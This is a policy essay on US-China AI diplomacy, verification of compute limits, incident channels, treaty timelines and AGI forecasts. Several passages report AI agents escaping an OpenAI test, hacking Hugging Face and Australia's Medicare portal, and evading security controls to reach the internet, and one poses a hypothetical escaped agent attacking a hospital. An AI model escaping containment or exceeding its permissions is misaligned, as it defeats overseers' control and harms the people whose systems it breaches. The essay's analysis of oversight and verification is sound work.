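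Hashes and sealed computers are meant to answer the inspector's questions without revealing anything else, but both sides have to trust the equipment. Each would worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in the computer that repeats the training steps. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for checking chips during design and manufacture, which found that none was enough on its own against a highly capable opponent. They would prefer each side to bring its own processors and watch the other's.

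Off-switches raise a harder political question because whoever renews the licences can turn off another country's AI, a power the IAEA has never had over nuclear plants. American companies design most advanced chips, so other countries would expect the American government to control the switches. One proposal would require approval from a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

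Rivals sometimes reveal secrets voluntarily. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position, and Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later. But neither company had to let anyone check the numbers.

### What would settle the argument

Optimists expect technology and political will to make up for each other's shortcomings. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, as long as they let inspectors into data centres. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to each of the practical problems they identified, including various ways to cheat. But they expect a determined state could get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress.

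Some critics doubt that compute will remain a useful target for verification. According to Ansari, Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, sees AI compute as "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling computer networks in general. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so fast that fixed thresholds will probably fail. If they are right, inspectors could monitor every large data centre and still miss a dangerous project.

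A realistic trial in a working data centre could settle part of this question. Inspectors would use network taps and power meters, and would rerun training steps. A second team would secretly run undeclared training jobs in randomly chosen weeks, and a third would try to learn the operator's secrets from everything the inspectors received. Optimists should expect the inspectors to catch nearly all the hidden jobs, raise few false alarms and leak nothing of value, while doubters should expect them to fail on at least one of these counts. Catching all of 59 hidden jobs would give about 95% confidence that the inspectors could catch at least 95% of similar ones.

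Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting much smaller, with one server running a model, one network device and one server for checking. They expect this to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Baker and colleagues also call for pilot projects and for teams that try to defeat them. The American and Chinese governments could each run such a trial at home without first reaching an agreement, though each would trust the results more if its own experts had tried to cheat the system.

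The trial would cover only chips that the inspectors already knew about, so even a perfect score would not disprove Mueller's prediction. His prediction depends on whether developers can train frontier models on small groups of chips scattered across many ordinary sites. Researchers could test that openly each year by comparing the best model trained this way with the best from a single large data centre. If the gap closed, inspectors would have to watch far more places, and counting chips from the factory onwards would matter more than visiting the largest data centres.

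## Can the United States and China agree while they compete?

Inspectors could use these methods in American and Chinese data centres only if both governments let them in, and neither has offered to. Since 2023 the two governments have agreed only on a few shared statements, a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Meanwhile, the United States has kept trying to limit the chips that Chinese developers can use.

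### One day in Geneva

Two weeks after their governments signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, President Biden and President Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. The officials met in Geneva for a day in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round of talks.

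Cooperation was easier when neither side had to give anything up. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in the UN General Assembly, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on capacity-building. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy already required this, and China had no obvious wish to do otherwise. The presidents did not agree on any way to verify it, which would have required showing each other parts of their nuclear command systems.

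### Three summits, two accounts

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they agreed to create a Board of Trade to work on tariffs, and AI has since become a subject of the trade talks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

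Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". It said both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. But the Chinese State Council's announcement, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The Chinese government either had not agreed to the new name or saw no need to use it.

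American officials did not present this as a major change. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the summit's working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

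The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. After the meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails". He also said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on two rules for military AI: humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

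The state news agency Xinhua published the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks, and should keep AI under human control. Xinhua reported no agreement on guardrails or military decisions.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
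|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | Next exchange by November 2026 | Next exchange in November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Guardrails | Both presidents favour "minimum" ones, which they did not define | Not mentioned in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |
| Military decisions | Humans must be involved | Xi said that AI must stay under human control, without mentioning the military |

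China may have agreed to more than it announced, or Trump and Bessent may have made some general remarks sound firmer than they were. Either way, it would be hard to hold China to a promise that only American officials have described. Even if the American account is accurate, neither side has explained how human involvement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

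### Whether the dialogue has met again

A person close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media commentary account, that the officials who met in September ran out of time for details and planned to deal with them in November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that they would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one. Bessent's own list, in a speech on 10 November, included methods of testing models before release and ways of keeping human judgement in command.

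On 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as due in November, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*.

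Neither government seems to have announced a working session since. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the White House may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. But if Trump and Xi did not discuss what "minimum" meant, they are unlikely to have agreed on reporting deadlines.

### What an incident channel could do

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese hospital. Officials in Beijing have to work out whether the American government ordered an attack. They start with a 20% suspicion that it did. They also believe that Washington would send a warning after 90% of real accidents, and would send a false one to cover up 30% of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 8%. If none arrives, it rises to about 64%. (All of these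 numbers are invented.)

A channel can therefore help two governments that expect each other to lie some of the time. But a government can only warn of an accident it knows about, and companies may be slow to report one, as OpenAI was after the Medicare break-in. If American officials heard about only half of all accidents in time, Beijing would learn very little from the channel, because a warning would lower its suspicion only to 14% and silence would raise it only to 24%. A rule that made companies report quickly to their own governments would help the channel as much as a direct line between the two capitals would.

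A crisis channel also works only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments promised in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, but if China closed an AI channel during every dispute over Taiwan, the channel would be unavailable when it was most needed.

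Agreeing on a channel is also much easier than agreeing on limits, because both countries gain from avoiding a war over an accident even if they keep racing. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state needs evidence that its rival is pacing, and accident reports don't provide that. They could still affect how each government sees the race. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without a record of incidents nobody can learn how the risks develop. A government that had read many reports of AI escaping from its makers might become less confident that it could control its own AI, and so have more reason to want limits.

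### Chips on the day of the summit

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, which took effect on the day of the meeting. They require a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. One of them, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

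A week before the summit, an editorial in China Daily accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Xi criticised protectionism in a speech on 18 November, but Xinhua's account of his meeting with Trump does not mention chips. China has responded by relying less on American suppliers. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, while China tried to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

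Bessent doesn't regard the controls as an obstacle to the agreement on military AI. He told CNBC that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His department leads the dialogue, while the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. He has acknowledged that the two departments have disagreed about those rules.

The United States has not publicly offered China more chips in return for limits on AI, and Belfield's chip agreement depends on that trade. But keeping chips out of the AI talks could help avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks, which became an exchange of complaints partly because Chinese officials raised the American restrictions and neither side was ready to give way. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

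### What other governments want

AI was a main subject at the UN General Assembly in the week of Xi's visit. In Aguirre's account of the week, the UN's Scientific Panel warned on Monday, 21 September, that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test that summer. The same day, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

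On Wednesday the Security Council heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had hacked. All three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, though the US government says it is protecting two of their companies from international rules.

The 22 countries cannot shut down a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, but they can decide who sells AI to their citizens. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also calls for licences before development, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI that improves itself. A country that excluded the leading developers would lose their products, so few governments are likely to do it alone. A group of countries could share the risk and would be harder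 for the companies to ignore.

China and the United States also disagree about how their dialogue relates to the UN. When a journalist asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Kratsios accepts the dialogue only as long as it does not lead to global governance of AI through the UN.

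Britain hopes to bring both countries into a wider agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Xi and Bessent have both spoken in favour of human control, so both governments might accept human oversight. Agreeing on independent checks would be much harder. The G20 works by consensus, and Stan notes that the United States has already asked it not to govern AI.

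Talks on autonomous weapons offer an earlier chance to turn the Shenzhen promise into a rule. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia also resisted binding rules.

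Definitions will matter in these negotiations too. In 2022 China proposed calling autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they met all five of its conditions, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so banning it would change little. To show that they meant what Bessent described, the United States and China could jointly propose requiring a person to approve each attack. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance, because a software update can remove the human from a drone's controls.

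### Hotlines before limits

The Cold War is a reason for hope, because the United States and the Soviet Union made agreements while they were competing hard. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a hotline. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of accidents that might involve a nuclear explosion, and in 1972 they signed their first limits on missiles. Over those nine years, the Soviet Union increased its intercontinental missiles from about 100 to about 1,500.

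But even that hotline was more definite than anything Washington and Beijing have published on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum with an annex that named the cities the cable would pass through and described the equipment each side would supply. Their 1971 agreement was binding and defined the accidents it covered. The AI statements are not binding, and Washington and Beijing have not published a definition of an incident.

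The 1972 limits on American and Soviet missiles also depended on conditions that AI lacks. Satellites could verify compliance, and the Soviet Union had caught up enough that neither side expected to win an unrestrained race. In AI, the United States is still ahead of China, especially in computing power, and wants to stay ahead.

The record so far fits a narrow kind of cooperation. Both governments want to avoid a conflict caused by an accident, and neither has accepted a limit on what its developers may build. Some developments in the coming months could change that assessment:

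1. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A published text that defined an incident, set a deadline and named the offices responsible would make the channel comparable to the Cold War agreements. Another promise to talk would not.
2. The two countries' tariff truce expires in January. Since the same officials handle trade and AI, a new tariff dispute would show whether they can keep the AI talks going through a quarrel.
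3. After the next serious incident, one government could warn the other before journalists find out. An alert about something embarrassing would be better evidence of good faith than any statement.
4. Technical experts could test the same model in both countries and compare their results. That would show whether they can agree on what is dangerous without revealing how either country trains its models.
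5. One government could offer a trade, such as more chips in return for a limit on training that both could check. This would be the clearest sign that they were moving from managing accidents to restraining the race, and neither has publicly made such an offer.

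## Is there time to agree before AGI?

Small steps such as a published incident procedure could come within weeks. An agreement that limited AI development would take longer. Governments have spent anywhere from nine months to 13 years negotiating comparable treaties, and then waited for enough countries to ratify them. Nobody knows how long they have before AGI, and forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

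### How long treaties take

The last column of the table shows when an AI treaty would take effect if talks began in January 2027 and went at the same speed.

| Agreement | Serious talks began | Signed | In force | AI treaty in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | August 1965 | July 1968 (2.9 years) | March 1970 (4.6 years) | Mid-2031 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 (13 years) | April 1997 (17 years) | About 2044 |
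| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 (9 months) | January 1989 (2.1 years) | Early 2029 |
| New START, the last US-Russian limit on nuclear weapons | April 2009 | April 2010 (1 year) | February 2011 (1.8 years) | Late 2028 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The NPT talks are dated here from the first American draft, but the UN General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961. The Montreal Protocol belongs to a framework convention that governments began discussing in 1982, so its nine months of negotiation followed years of groundwork. New START was also quick because American and Russian negotiators could draw on the definitions and inspections of a 1991 treaty.

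Negotiators on frontier AI have no earlier treaty to copy. WAICO's founders set it up in less than a year, but they asked governments for very little.

### What the forecasters expect

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates. They come from a survey of AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026.

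| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
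| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |

The different milestones explain some of the gap, since AI could take over research inside one company years before it matched good lawyers and accountants at an affordable price. But the two groups also disagree. Lifland and his colleagues see a fair chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything two decades earlier, even though that is harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals.

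The panel's median dates are also less reassuring than they seem. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive this century and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying these gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and the same calculation gives about 40% by 2050. A treaty that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention could easily come too late, even if the cautious forecasters are right.

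Recent results favour the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In the panel's own survey, for example, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

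The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, which they later raised to 75%. Their forecast dates also change a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for fully automated coding more than a year earlier. In August he gave even odds that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027.

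### METR's estimate of the speed-up

Much of the latest change came from one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives their range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

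METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research. Lifland and his colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They shortened their forecasts in response, but a surprise that big is also a reason to doubt the model or METR's estimate.

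The estimate is less certain than the headline figure suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much ordinary work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

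If the pace of AI progress has really doubled and stays at that level, three years of treaty talks would see as much progress as six years did before. If each improvement also speeds up the next, the talks would fall behind much faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, though one could still appear. For instance, progress on checkable tasks might help less with the parts of research that depend on judgement or slow experiments.

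### Whether slowing down buys enough time

Developers could give negotiators more time by slowing down. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the decision and that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay.

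Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. (He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.)

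Six weeks is how long one training run has to wait, while two to three days is how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Its staff can use existing models to run experiments and improve their methods, and the postponed run can then use whatever they learn. Suppose that having the new model six weeks earlier would have made research 5% to 7% faster during those weeks. Doing without it for 42 days would then cost the company between two and three days of research. (This is only an illustration, and the AI Futures Project's model is more complicated.)

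Both figures can therefore be right. A six-week pause may matter a great deal to a company that could lose customers to a rival, yet be of almost no use to a diplomat. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up by pausing. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

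Restricting how developers use new models would slow research more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests that legislators start by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The effect would build up because every new model would start speeding up research later.

| Measure | Delay to AI that replaces AI researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
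|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, and the uncertainty around them is large. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Negotiators needed more than twice that long for the Montreal Protocol, the quickest of the four treaties to reach signature.

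In an earlier essay Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, whereas Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. An American slowdown of more than 6 to 12 months would use up the lead over China, so a longer one probably needs Chinese agreement, which the slowdown was meant to allow time to reach. At most, the United States could slow down alone for part of that lead and use the time to negotiate.

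Lifland would go further. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if the negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants coordination with China alongside export controls. His plan gives negotiators less time than a pause would, but the United States would lose less if the talks failed.

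### Whether a crisis speeds agreement

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. That summer, other agents escaped an OpenAI test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR later investigated how those agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI paused training in September because a model had got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, Lotz reports.

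By the end of September, 22 countries had declared that AI must stay under human control, the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel, and American companies had signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. The incidents helped put AI on the agenda, though Xi's visit to Washington would have produced announcements anyway. None of these steps legally required any government to warn another.

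National governments and companies can move faster. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down on 12 September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. But agreeing in principle required little of them, and neither the American nor the Chinese government turned the idea into a rule.

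Governments made law quickly after the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, states adopted the convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents, and it took effect on 27 October. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign.

Several things made this possible. The IAEA already existed and had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before, so diplomats had something to work from. The convention needed only three states to take effect. It required governments to share information but not to close reactors or admit inspectors, and it let them choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

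Within months of the accident, states had accepted a duty to warn one another, but a general duty to prevent accidents by running reactors safely took far longer. States did not sign the Convention on Nuclear Safety until September 1994, and it took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after the accident. Even then, it relied on governments reviewing one another's reports.

An AI disaster might speed up agreement less than Chernobyl did. Radiation over Sweden pointed to a Soviet reactor, whereas a cyberattack by an escaped AI might look like the work of a rival government. Each side could then decide that it needed better AI for defence. The best opening for agreement would be a frightening accident that people could still contain, and the summer's incidents fit that description quite well.

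### What waiting costs

Some people think the time needed to negotiate a treaty matters less than the time left to people who are already ill or old. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously.

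His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise average life expectancy if the chance of extinction was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40.

That compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Most supporters of an agreement want to build it later, so the answer depends on how much safer each year of waiting makes it. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing disaster and a 90% chance of saving those people, building it a year earlier would save about 0.7% of the people alive today, on average. On these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A year of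 safety research that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would justify the delay, but a year in which companies merely waited would not.

Bostrom's more detailed models also account for safety research, quality of life and a preference for getting benefits sooner. Accepting high risks is often the best choice in these models, but under many assumptions he recommends that developers reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, because they would then have the actual system to study. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

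One reply is that these calculations leave out future generations, whose interests would justify a longer delay. Consent also matters, because a patient chooses to have surgery, but a few companies would be making that choice for 8 billion people.

Bostrom's plan also needs an agreement. A company that paused just after reaching AGI would be doing so when its rivals had the most to gain by continuing. Unless governments had already agreed on who would stop, for how long and who would check, the pause would last only until those rivals caught up. The case for reaching AGI quickly is therefore not a reason to delay negotiations.

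### What could come in months

The past cases suggest roughly how long different agreements on AI might take.

| Time needed | Possible agreement | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | The United States and China each announce a waiting period for new models | In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced matching cuts in short-range nuclear weapons eight days apart |
| About six months | A binding duty to report AI incidents | The 1986 notification convention |
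| One to two years | A US-Chinese limit on the largest training runs, with inspectors in declared data centres | New START, though its negotiators had an earlier treaty to build on |
| Five years or more | A worldwide treaty with its own inspectorate | The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Five to eight years | Automatic checks inside most AI chips | Ansari's estimate of late 2031 to 2034 |

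The quickest agreements are also the easiest to break. Bush and Gorbachev didn't let each other verify their cuts, and American officials later complained that Russia had not completed all of its own. A US-Chinese waiting period would have the same weakness, since neither government could see whether the other's labs were using a new model early. It would be useful once inspections began, because inspectors would have a specific rule to check.

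American law adds another delay because a formal treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. This is why New START took ten months to go from signature to entry into force. A president can make a political commitment without waiting for the Senate, but the next president can quickly drop it.

If AI can replace the best AI researchers by the end of 2027, only the first two items in the table are likely to be ready in time, and the third would need an unusually fast start. If the expert panel's median is right, there is time for all five. Governments can start on the parts that take longest without deciding which forecast is right. Engineers can test verification equipment and lawyers can draft inspection rules before the United States and China agree to use either. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an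 international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI.
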